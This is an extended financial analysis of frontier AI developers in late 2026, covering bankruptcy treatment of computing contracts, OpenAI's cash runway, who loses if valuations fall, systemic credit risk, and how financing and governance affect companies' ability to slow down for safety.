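The same deal would be difficult at a developer with large computing contracts. The suppliers would hold claims against a company that had lost its staff. They could ask a court to undo the deal if the buyer had paid less than fair value while the developer was insolvent. A buyer would have to pay enough to satisfy the suppliers, or buy the whole company and its contracts. SpaceX bought all of xAI and then repaid xAI's debts.

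### What bankruptcy law does with long contracts

An American company that wants to keep operating through bankruptcy files under Chapter 11. It doesn't have to prove that its debts exceed its assets. Creditors must stop collecting old debts while the company and the court work out a plan, and the company can take out new loans that rank ahead of older claims.

The company can also choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep, but it has to keep or reject each one as a whole. It can't, for example, keep a low price and drop the minimum payment. To keep a contract, it has to pay what it already owes under it and show that it can pay in future. If it rejects the contract, the law treats this as a breach just before the filing, and the supplier gets a claim for damages. That claim ranks with other unsecured debts, however recent or important the contract was.

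Suppose a developer in bankruptcy rejects a cloud contract with four years left at $10bn a year. The supplier can rent the capacity to others for 70% of the price, so it loses $12bn of the $40bn it expected, ignoring interest. If unsecured creditors receive 30 cents on the dollar, the supplier recovers $3.6bn of that loss. A supplier with a take-or-pay contract would probably claim the whole $40bn, and the court would have to decide whether to subtract the income from renting out the capacity.

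A company in bankruptcy can also use the threat of rejecting contracts to negotiate better terms. The office company WeWork signed long leases and rented desks to customers who could leave at short notice, much as Anthropic has long computing contracts and many customers who pay by use, though WeWork also had several billion dollars of ordinary debt. After WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023, it left about 170 locations and negotiated lower rents at about 190 others, which cut its future rent by more than $12bn, or roughly half.

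Leases have extra rules, and they favour the owners of equipment and buildings in different ways:

| | Cloud service contract | Equipment lease | Lease of a building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment while the company decides | for what it uses | full rent from 60 days after filing | full rent from the start, though a court can let it pay the first 60 days' rent late |
| Deadline for deciding | approval of the final plan, unless the court sets an earlier date | same as for a cloud contract | 120 days, or 210 with an extension |
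| Cap on the claim for future payments | none | none | one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is more, up to three years' rent |

A landlord with 12 years left on a data centre lease at $1bn a year can claim at most about $1.8bn for future rent, plus any arrears. The owner of chips leased on the same terms could claim the whole $12bn, less what it earned by leasing them to somebody else. Because the cap doesn't apply to services, a company that provides a building together with power and cooling has a reason to argue that its contract is for a service.

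The court also checks whether a lease is really a loan. For example, if the developer can buy the chips for a token sum when the lease ends, the court will usually treat their owner as a secured lender. The developer can then keep the chips, and the lender's claim is secured only up to what they are worth. This legal test is separate from the accounting rules that put xAI's lease on SpaceX's balance sheet.

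The code protects two rights that cloud companies have negotiated. If a developer rejects a licence to its technology, the customer can usually keep using the technology as it stood when the developer filed for bankruptcy, as long as it keeps paying royalties. Microsoft could therefore probably keep its rights to OpenAI's models, which would lower what a rival would pay for the models. With the court's permission, a creditor can also generally subtract what the company owes it from what it owes the company. Amazon's right to recover its notes from payments it owes Anthropic would therefore probably survive a bankruptcy.

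### Dividing $60bn

Suppose somebody buys a failed developer for $60bn. Creditors and suppliers have claims of $20bn, and holders of preferred stock have $100bn of preferences that all rank equally. The creditors and suppliers receive their full $20bn, and the preferred holders share the remaining $40bn, which is 40 cents for each dollar they invested. The ordinary shareholders get nothing, as they would at any price up to $120bn.

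The result changes quickly if the developer has rejected computing contracts, because the damages join the creditors' claims:

| Claims of creditors and suppliers | Creditors receive, per dollar | Preferred holders receive, per dollar | Ordinary shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 100 cents | 40 cents | nothing |
| $50bn | 100 cents | 10 cents | nothing |
| $100bn | 60 cents | nothing | nothing |

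The split among investors also depends on their preferences ranking equally. If the latest investors had $50bn of preferences ranking ahead of the other $50bn, they would take all $40bn left in the first row, or 80 cents on the dollar, and the earlier investors would get nothing. The terms of OpenAI's preferred stock aren't public.

Staff mostly hold ordinary shares or promises of them. Their unpaid wages have priority over suppliers' claims, but only up to $17,150 each for work in the previous 180 days. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that former employees of the bank Lehman Brothers who claimed the value of stock awards they had never received ranked with shareholders. A buyer that wants the engineers would probably insist on setting something aside for them. If that pool were $3bn, the preferred holders in the first row would receive 37 cents instead of 40. They might well agree, because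 the company would be worth much less than $60bn without its staff.

### How long OpenAI's money would last

These outcomes matter most for OpenAI, but its position is better than its cash at the start of the year suggested. It held roughly $25bn of cash at the end of 2025. Including marketable securities, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026* puts the total at $40bn on that date and $73bn three months later. By the end of September OpenAI had more than $100bn, according to people familiar with the matter cited in 东方财富网's *OpenAI预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元 远高于年初预计的250亿美元* (2026).

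The figures are consistent if investors had by then paid in all of March's $122bn except Amazon's conditional $35bn. OpenAI would have started the year with $40bn, received $87bn and burned $27bn in nine months, leaving $100bn. It expects to burn $45bn in 2026, which would leave $18bn for the last quarter.

The test uses these assumptions:

- OpenAI had $100bn on 30 September and received another $11bn in November.
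- It burns $18bn in the fourth quarter of 2026, which leaves $93bn at the end of the year.
- If revenue meets the forecast, it burns $40bn in 2027 and about $64bn a year after that, the average implied by its July presentation.
- OpenAI spends what it planned whatever its revenue, so each missing dollar of revenue adds a dollar to cash burn. If revenue falls short, the burn continues at its 2027 rate in 2028.
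- Nobody provides new money. This leaves out the last $9bn of the autumn round, Amazon's $35bn and any stock market listing.

OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105bn for 2027. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that revenue is expected to be nearly $13bn in the fourth quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow by about 30% every quarter to reach the forecast. If revenue instead stayed at its fourth-quarter level throughout 2027, OpenAI would reach about half of the forecast.

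| Revenue in 2027 | Growth per quarter | Cash burn in 2027 | Cash at the end of 2027 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105bn | about 30% | $40bn | $53bn | late October 2028 |
| $75bn | about 15% | $70bn | $23bn | late April 2028 |
| $52.5bn | none | $92.5bn | $0.5bn | about the start of 2028 |

Counting from early December 2026, the runway is nearly 23 months if OpenAI meets its forecast and about 13 months if it reaches half of it. Its bank credit lines would add a month at most in either case, if they are undrawn and the banks still allow OpenAI to use them. 杨's *怕错过OpenAI IPO？* reports that OpenAI enlarged its main line to $4.7bn in March 2026, and the loan from Bank of America brought the total to about $5.2bn.

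The bottom row overstates costs, because some of them fall with revenue. OpenAI's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, so serving customers cost about 61 cents per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI saved half of that on each dollar of revenue it lost, it would burn about $77bn in 2027 at half the forecast revenue, and its cash would last until about mid-March 2028. It could make the cash last longer by cutting research and marketing.

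The table also overstates how long a company has, because suppliers ask for payment in advance and banks withdraw credit when they see trouble coming, before the cash runs out. If OpenAI's revenue stopped growing and this happened when it had about six months of cash left, it would happen around the middle of 2027. OpenAI plans to list that year, so it would be trying to sell shares to the public with flat revenue. If it had to postpone the listing, Amazon's conditional $35bn would be in doubt too.

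Whether suppliers would agree to new terms depends partly on what else they could do with the capacity. The Information ran *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) alongside a story on unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If chips are becoming easier to rent, a supplier that loses OpenAI as a customer will have more trouble replacing it and more reason to compromise. The supplier will also have a larger damages claim if OpenAI rejects the contract in court.

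### Investors' doubts and the company's case

Investors in late 2026 are worried about OpenAI's spending and unsure whether to believe its figures. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that the company told investors in September that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would be $50bn, nearly $20bn less than it had indicated a month before. He cites the *Financial Times* on investors' frustration with how little they can see of the company's finances. An adviser to wealthy individuals told the newspaper that none of their clients was interested in the latest funding round.

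Dina writes that OpenAI has given investors more time to join that round. Two investors said it might have to list at less than $1.25tn, which would be a down round, unless sentiment about AI improves. Anthropic's shares were already trading below their listing price, at a valuation of about $1.4tn.

The doubts began before the autumn. Friedman (2026), in *OpenAI's Q4 2026 IPO Might not Happen*, discusses an April *Wall Street Journal* report that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. The company had missed several monthly revenue targets. Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" and said they agreed on buying as much computing power as they could. Friedman points out that their response didn't address whether OpenAI could pay for it.

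OpenAI's best answer is its growth since then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter and almost three times that of a year earlier. The company now expects revenue for 2026 to be about 16% higher than it had forecast. Its adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and its sales to businesses doubled and now provide more than half of revenue. But the loss still grew by $0.8bn, so OpenAI has more to fund even though the loss is a smaller share of revenue.

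Friar told an event in San Francisco that the spending is meant to create future revenue, not an immediate return (中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026)). She said investors ask most about trust and how OpenAI will make money, and she hopes to earn more from ChatGPT's many free users, partly through advertising. Advertising is the weakest part of the forecast. The Next Web reported in June that OpenAI expected its advertising revenue to rise from $2.4bn in 2026 to $102bn in 2030. The advertising group WPP expects the whole market for advertising in AI search and chatbots, including Google's share, to be worth slightly less that year, about $101bn.

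Still, people have predicted a cash crisis at OpenAI and been wrong about the timing. In January 2026 bankers told IFR that OpenAI faced a $20bn shortfall that year, and two months later the company announced the $122bn round. Mallaby told IFR that "this year maybe they squeak through and next year they hit the wall". OpenAI would start 2027 with more than $90bn in the bank, so for a crisis to happen that year, either its revenue would have to stop growing while it kept spending as planned, or its suppliers and investors would have to lose confidence well before the money ran out.

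## Who loses when valuations fall

Many more people own shares in frontier developers than did a year ago, and they would take the first losses. Until June 2026, stock market investors could own a frontier developer only by buying shares in a company such as Google or Meta, which makes most of its money from other businesses. SpaceX listed that month, and Anthropic followed in November.

### Who holds the shares

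When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Later funding rounds have diluted them all. If the foundation has neither bought nor sold shares since, it now owns about 22%, worth some $270bn at the autumn price. Almost all of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value.

A developer in trouble may cut jobs just as its employees' shares lose value. Some employees can also owe more tax on their shares than the shares are worth. Suppose an employee uses an option to buy shares for $5 each when they are worth $80, and keeps them past the end of the year. The American alternative minimum tax can take up to 28% of the $75 difference, or $21 a share. If the price then falls to $16, the employee could owe $5 more per share than the shares are worth. After the crash of 2000,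 many technology workers owed tax on nearly worthless shares.

Venture capital funds are under less pressure. They invest money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, who usually can't withdraw it for about ten years, and they borrow little. A fall in value therefore doesn't force them to sell, though it makes their next fund harder to raise. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments, can wait even longer. Anthropic's early backers include the venture firms Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures and Sequoia, and state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, according to Nolan.

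Large technology companies report gains on their stakes in AI developers as profit. Amazon booked $16.8bn of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. While Anthropic was private, Amazon revalued its preferred stock only after events such as a funding round. Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, a fall in their price should reach Amazon's accounts within a quarter. Microsoft has recorded a share of OpenAI's losses each quarter instead of changes in OpenAI's valuation, so a fall in that valuation would not reduce Microsoft's profit unless Microsoft wrote the stake down.

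Small investors became shareholders when developers listed on the stock market. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on sale for them, worth up to $18.7bn at $83 a share. Other investors hold developers' shares without having chosen them, because an index fund buys whatever its index contains. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted in June that SpaceX's listing would be an early test of new rules for admitting companies to indices.

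A broad American index fund owns more of Anthropic through its shares in Amazon and Google than it owns directly. The public bought about 6% of the company in the listing, while Amazon and Google were due to own about 28% between them.

### What a 50% fall would do

The table starts from OpenAI's $1.25tn valuation in its autumn round and Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, then halves both. It assumes that SoftBank has paid everything it committed and that Amazon converts its remaining notes.

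| Holder | Paid | Stake now | Stake after a 50% fall | Gain or loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, about 13% of OpenAI | $64.6bn | $163bn | $81bn | gain of $17bn |
| Amazon, about 3.5bn Anthropic shares | $18bn | $291bn | $145bn | gain of $127bn |
| Google, 13.7% of Anthropic | at least $22.5bn | $202bn | $101bn | gain of up to $79bn |
| Buyers in Anthropic's listing | $93.5bn | $93.5bn | $46.8bn | loss of $46.8bn |

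When investors bought matters more than how much they own, because only the latest buyers would end up with less than they paid. If shares fell to about $41, Series H investors, who paid $58.90 in May, would lose about 30%, while those who bought in February at roughly $25 would still be up by two thirds. By early December, buyers in the listing had already lost about 6%.

A holder can be in profit on its stake and still be in financial trouble. Half the value of SoftBank's stake, for example, would be eight times the $10bn loan secured on it, but SoftBank's other debts are much larger. Amazon would lose $146bn on paper, about seven times its third-quarter net income, but could still pay all its bills from its shops and cloud business.

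### Why a boom funded by shares may do less harm

Many economists think a boom that ends in losses for shareholders does less damage than one that ends in losses for lenders. Their argument depends on three claims: a fall in share prices causes no defaults, shareholders can absorb the loss, and banks therefore keep lending to everyone else.

Banks are central to the argument because they have so little capital of their own. Suppose a bank has lent 100, using 92 from depositors and other creditors and 8 from its shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the bank's capital drops to 3. If it has to hold capital equal to 8% of its loans, it can now support only 37.5 of lending, but 95 is still outstanding. It must raise new capital or cut its lending by more than half, which hurts borrowers who had nothing to do with the original losses. If households had instead held shares worth 100 that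 fell to 50, they would have lost ten times as much, but no bank would have had to withdraw a loan.

The main historical evidence comes from *Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015), which studies share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years. It counts a bubble when real prices rose more than one standard deviation above their trend and later fell by more than 15% within three years. When bank lending had grown slowly beforehand, the recessions that followed share bubbles were little worse than ordinary ones. Share bubbles with fast lending growth led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries, and house price bubbles with fast lending growth had the worst outcomes.

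*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 42 countries since 1950. When borrowing and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, among either businesses or households, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither had grown rapidly.

The last two American busts fit this pattern:

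| | After the technology boom | After the housing boom |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 share index | 49% (2000–02) | 57% (2007–09) |
| Length of recession | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fall in output | less than 1% | about 4% |
| Peak unemployment | 6.3% | 10% |
| Bank failures | 17 (2000–02) | 322 (2008–10) |

Shareholders lost roughly half their money in both the 2000 and 2008 crashes. But banks and other heavily indebted companies held the mortgages that failed in 2008, while few of them had held technology shares in 2000.

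Two busts can't settle the matter, though. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1% between 2001 and 2003, which helped the economy but also encouraged the borrowing that went wrong later. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), says governments now have much less room to respond to a shock because public debt, inflation and borrowing costs are all high. *Leveraged Bubbles* measures credit by bank lending, but AI companies borrow mostly through bonds and private credit funds, so a repeat of the study might count the AI boom as having little credit behind it.

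### Debt around the developers

Falling share prices are unlikely to cause defaults at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have few loans, but the risk is much greater for the companies around them. Vamvakidis and Wu report that the IMF reviewed 14 circular financing deals made since 2023. Investors had put in about $300bn of equity and $650bn of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4tn in future revenue, so debt made up 68% of the funding.

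Borrowing is also growing quickly. Companies worldwide had issued about $450bn of AI-related debt by early September 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Bank of England figures in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026). The same article reports that Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to issue $440bn of bonds in 2027, and data centre and other AI projects to raise around $300bn more.

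Estimates of AI's share of the bond market vary widely. The Bank of England expects AI-related bonds from the large cloud companies to exceed $305bn in 2026, around 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance (reported in Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Fortune (2026) puts AI's share of investment-grade issuance at nearly half. Fortune's figure must count many more companies as AI-related and may cover only the American market. Either way, a fund that buys a bit of every bond now has a sizeable position in AI.

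OpenAI's suppliers use its payments to repay their own lenders. If investors stop buying OpenAI's shares, the first defaults may therefore be at a data centre company that never issued shares to those investors. In 2000, by contrast, many of the internet companies that failed had little debt.

### Whether shareholders can absorb the losses

Amazon, Google and the sovereign funds can absorb a 50% fall, but investors who borrowed to buy, as SoftBank did, may not be able to. The Bank of England's July report found that borrowing in share markets had "increased significantly" (Regulation Tomorrow (2026)), and Vamvakidis and Wu write that investors have been borrowing to buy AI shares. When these investors sell to repay their loans, prices fall further and more lenders demand repayment.

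Ordinary savers are less diversified than they used to be. In October 2025, Bank of England staff calculated in *All chips in!* that AI shares made up roughly 44% of the S&P 500's value. If those shares halved in value and the others didn't change, the index would fall about 22%. The IMF wrote the same month that concentration in some parts of the market had reached historic highs.

Households that feel poorer spend less, even if none of them defaults. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compares American counties whose residents owned different amounts of shares, and estimates that people cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for every dollar of share value they lose. If the companies in the S&P 500 are worth about $60tn, a 22% fall would destroy $13tn of wealth and reduce yearly spending by up to $400bn, a little over 1% of American output.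 The true effect would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares, but it would still be enough to turn slow growth into a mild recession.

A fall would also reduce investment. Spending on data centres, chips and related equipment has reached about 1% of output in the economies most exposed to AI, so halving it would reduce their output by about half a percent before any knock-on effects. This could happen without any defaults, because a developer that can't sell shares stops ordering capacity, and builders and chipmakers lose the work. Falling business investment was the main cause of the 2001 recession. So the evidence that equity-funded booms do less harm applies more to banking crises than to recessions.

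### What the official bodies think

Assessments have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025, Bank of England staff concluded that a fall in AI share prices wouldn't necessarily have severe effects on financial stability, but that debt, including hidden debt, could make the effects worse, according to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025). Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees took a similar view in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. They thought the risks "appear moderate" but expected debt to fund more of the boom. They also noted that share prices had risen much more than the prices of AI companies' debt, which suggests that shareholders were more optimistic than lenders.

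By June, Zhang Tao, who represents the BIS in Asia, was warning that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes", Fortune reports. His reason was that much of the money comes through hedge funds and private credit funds, which regulators supervise less closely than banks. This challenges the argument for equity-funded booms, because losses can spread quickly without passing through a bank.

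According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), AI is one of three risks that the IMF emphasises in its October report, and none of them need threaten stability by itself. The danger comes if weaknesses elsewhere in the financial system amplify the shock and reduce the supply of credit, a step that the three-part argument rules out. The IMF tested the world's banks against a severe general downturn, rather than an AI crash, and found that banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The IMF also worries about funds that have promised to lend to companies on demand, since many borrowers could ask for the money at once. It wants regulators to make banks hold more capital against AI lending and to limit how much of that lending they can do.

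The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is the most recent of these assessments and the most concerned with links between markets. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and concludes that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank puts the total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the large cloud companies at more than $4tn, and thinks AI borrowing may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. Yet it found that the autumn's market swings had spread little and that British banks were resilient. It reports that valuations still looked high on some measures even after falling.

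The three bodies differ mainly in which link they expect to fail. Zhang worries about how quickly lightly regulated funds might sell, the IMF about banks and about circular deals that lose value together, and the Bank of England about connections that nobody can see clearly. Much of the apparent disagreement over the severity of the risk comes from timing, because the mildest assessments are the oldest and AI companies have borrowed heavily since.

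### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The fall in share prices since then has been a partial test. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell 6.4%. Investors lost more than $3tn that day, the worst for technology shares since the pandemic. Prices fell again in the week of 16 November, when the companies in the broader Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4tn of value, and then partly recovered. In early December the Composite was still about 12% below its October record, a much smaller fall than the 78% it lost between 2000 and 2002.

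The cause of the fall also limits what anyone can learn from it. Investors sold after Democrats won control of Congress and several governorships, because many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres. Goldman's economists doubt that federal rules will change much, but think local moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. Limits on building would hurt chipmakers and data centre companies, but could make existing computing capacity more valuable. A fall that began with disappointing revenue would damage the developers' ability to pay their bills, but no such fall has happened yet.

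Lenders did react. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark, and it widens when lenders become nervous. Reuters analysed 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 and found very uneven changes over three months, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). The last column is a rough estimate for a bond with four and a half years left:

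| Borrower | Median rise in spread | Fall in the bond's price |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | about 0.6% |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 points | about 1% |
| Data centre projects | 1.18 points | about 4.5% |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | about 7% |

Lenders to the four richest companies lost almost nothing, and losses were larger the more a borrower depended on debt and on future AI revenue. This is some evidence that lenders can tell good borrowers from bad ones, which makes a general credit squeeze less likely. It also shows that AI debt and AI shares fall together, so bondholders are less protected than their priority over shareholders suggests.

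Spreads in the wider market had been rising before the shares fell. On 4 November the spread on American investment-grade bonds was within 0.04 percentage points of its March high of 0.93. This was partly because of the amount of new debt. The five largest cloud companies, including Oracle, sold $67bn of bonds in a single week around the end of October, and AI borrowers were paying about 0.18 points extra to sell new bonds in November, compared with less than 0.07 for others. The full 0.18 points costs $45m a year on a $25bn issue, which is too little to matter to any of these companies. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the fall in share prices worse by reducing their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was small.

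Both developers could still raise money. OpenAI received $11bn from investors the day after the crash of 5 November. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range in the same week that the Nasdaq lost $4tn. That sale is weak evidence of what would happen in a worse market, since Anthropic had more cash than it needed and could have waited.

OpenAI has had less success raising the other $9bn of its round, which it was still seeking in early December. Its third-quarter operating loss was larger than Anthropic's total operating loss since its founding, Dina writes, although investors valued the two companies within about 12% of each other. "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," an investor in both told the *Financial Times*.

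## How the financing mix affects decisions, including decisions on safety

Managers often own shares and usually act for shareholders, who elect most boards. At a company with a lot of debt, decisions that suit shareholders, including decisions about safety, can be bad for the company as a whole.

### Gambling with lenders' money

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) described the problem now called risk-shifting. Suppose a company owes 90 and can choose between two projects. The safe one will certainly make the company worth 100. The risky one has an even chance of making it worth 160 or 20.

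| | Company worth | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Risky project succeeds | 160 | 90 | 70 |
| Risky project fails | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Risky project on average | 90 | 55 | 35 |

The risky project reduces total value by 10 on average, but it more than triples shareholders' expected payoff because lenders bear most of the losses. For a frontier developer, such a project might be releasing a powerful model before its safety tests are complete.

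Shareholders' temptation to choose the risky project depends on the size of the debt. With a debt of D, they get 100 − D from the safe project and, if D is at least 20, an average of 80 − D/2 from the risky one. These amounts are equal at D = 40. Below that, shareholders prefer the safe project because they would bear enough of the loss themselves.

Debt overhang can keep new investors away from a struggling developer, and it can also stop existing owners from putting in more money. Suppose a company has assets worth 60 and owes 100. A project that costs 30 and returns 35 would raise the value of the company's assets to 95, all of which would go to the lenders. Shareholders would spend 30 and get nothing back, so they would refuse, even though the project would make a profit of 5. Better protection against model theft could be a project like this.

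Research on other industries gives more support to the worry that debt makes companies underspend on safety than to the worry that it makes them gamble. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after falls in cash flow, and dropped after cash windfalls. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Erik Gilje, 2016) found that companies took less investment risk as they approached financial distress, the opposite of what risk-shifting theory predicts. Gilje attributes this partly to short-term loans and to the conditions banks attach to their lending. Lenders gain nothing from a gamble that pays off, so lenders who monitor a company closely can make it more careful.

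### Whether equity removes the pressure

When a company has no debt, its shareholders bear all of its gains and losses. They therefore prefer a guaranteed 100 to a gamble that averages 90, and they will spend 30 to get 35.

Preferred stock can bring risk-shifting back, because ordinary shareholders rank behind it. If preferred stock replaced the debt of 90, its holders might have the right to take either 90 or half the company. Even if the company were worth 160, they would take the 90, because half would be only 80. Ordinary shareholders would again get 10 from the safe project and 35 on average from the risky one. At a private developer, the shareholders tempted to gamble would mostly be founders and staff. For OpenAI this would matter only if its value fell a very long way, since investors have put in far less than its $1.25tn valuation.

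Equity doesn't require scheduled payments, so a developer with plenty of cash and no fixed bills could hold back a model for a year without breaking any contract. A developer that missed debt payments because of such a delay would be in default.

But a developer that burns cash has to keep finding new shareholders, so their opinion of a pause matters. Suppose OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons and investors wrongly concluded that the company was worth 30% less than $1.25tn. If it then sold shares at that valuation to raise the $40bn it expects to burn in 2027, its existing shareholders would lose about $16bn to the new ones, a little over 1% of the company's value. A company that didn't need the money could wait for investors to change their minds and would lose nothing.

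The direct cost of selling shares too cheaply is therefore modest. It would be worse if investors refused to buy at all, as some did in OpenAI's autumn round. Investors can also reward growth by contract, as Google does by making some of the money it has yet to invest in Anthropic depend on revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that many trillions of dollars of capital are lined up against even a slight slowdown.

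Equity is patient once the money is in the bank, but OpenAI will have to satisfy investors again much sooner than Anthropic.

### What a pause costs when computing is already ordered

Long-term computing contracts can put pressure even on a company with plenty of equity, because it must pay suppliers whether or not it trains or releases anything. For example, a developer might have 12 in cash, monthly revenue of 4, and monthly costs of 3 for computing and 1 for everything else. Suppose it withholds its next model and loses customers to rivals until monthly revenue falls to 2. If its computing bill is fixed, it loses 2 a month and its cash lasts six months. If it can halve the bill, it loses 0.5 a month and its cash lasts two years.

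Delaying a training run costs less than withholding a finished model, because the chips set aside for training can often serve customers instead. When computing is as scarce as it was in the third quarter of 2026, a delay might save money by reducing the need for short-term capacity. If demand were weak, the chips would stand idle while the developer still had to pay for them. A developer that withholds a finished model loses the revenue from it in either case.

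Anthropic has about $900bn of purchase and lease commitments. Kahn reports that it told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet them. Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how managers decide. But the arithmetic behind it is sound, and Anthropic also expects its growth rate to decline. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company also warned that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth, which it needs to meet its commitments.

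The contracts could also encourage risk-shifting, because a supplier with a fixed claim is much like a lender. At the listing price, Anthropic's commitments make up 26% to 29% of the combined value of its shares and commitments. That is below the 40% at which shareholders in the earlier example start to prefer the gamble. If the shares halved in value, the figure would rise to between 41% and 44%. The comparison is rough, because the 40% comes from an invented project and some of the commitments depend on conditions. But a fall in valuation would increase shareholders' incentive to gamble even if Anthropic signed nothing new.

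### Who can decide to slow down at Anthropic

Ordinary shareholders can usually replace directors who put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic has separated voting rights from financial stakes to make this harder. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class of stock | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public and other investors | one per share | yes |
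| N | mainly strategic business partners | none, except where the law requires them | yes |
| F | a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters | none |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | only on certain matters | none |

Outside investors can't replace the board. They hold at most 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and the trust chooses most of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google would gain from faster growth both as shareholders and as suppliers, but they hold mostly non-voting shares.

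Investors once had more power over the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe for stockholders and said the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* later cited the same clause as a reason to doubt the trust's power. The doubt was reasonable because investors had supplied nearly all the money.

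After the listing, founders matter more than investors to Anthropic's decisions. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if employees agree, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The founders keep their 50.1% of the votes however many of their ordinary shares they sell, so other shareholders can't overrule them, whether they want more speed or more caution.

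Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This lets them put safety ahead of profit, but the people who would suffer from an accident can't make them do so, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over that balance. At a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth.

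OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and has a safety committee that can halt a release. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a large financial stake in the company, so a long pause would cost it money, though a disaster that ruined the company would cost it more.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to make the model behave more reliably as intended. According to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay, and it could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic is also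 moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Anthropic could easily afford the six-week delay. Six weeks of its purchase and lease commitments come to about $8bn, or around 3% of its cash and short-term investments, and its existing models kept earning revenue throughout. No lender or supplier had to agree. Anthropic had raised enough from shareholders to slow down for a while despite its contracts, but a six-week delay can't show whether it could afford to stop training for a year, or to keep a profitable model off the market while rivals released theirs.

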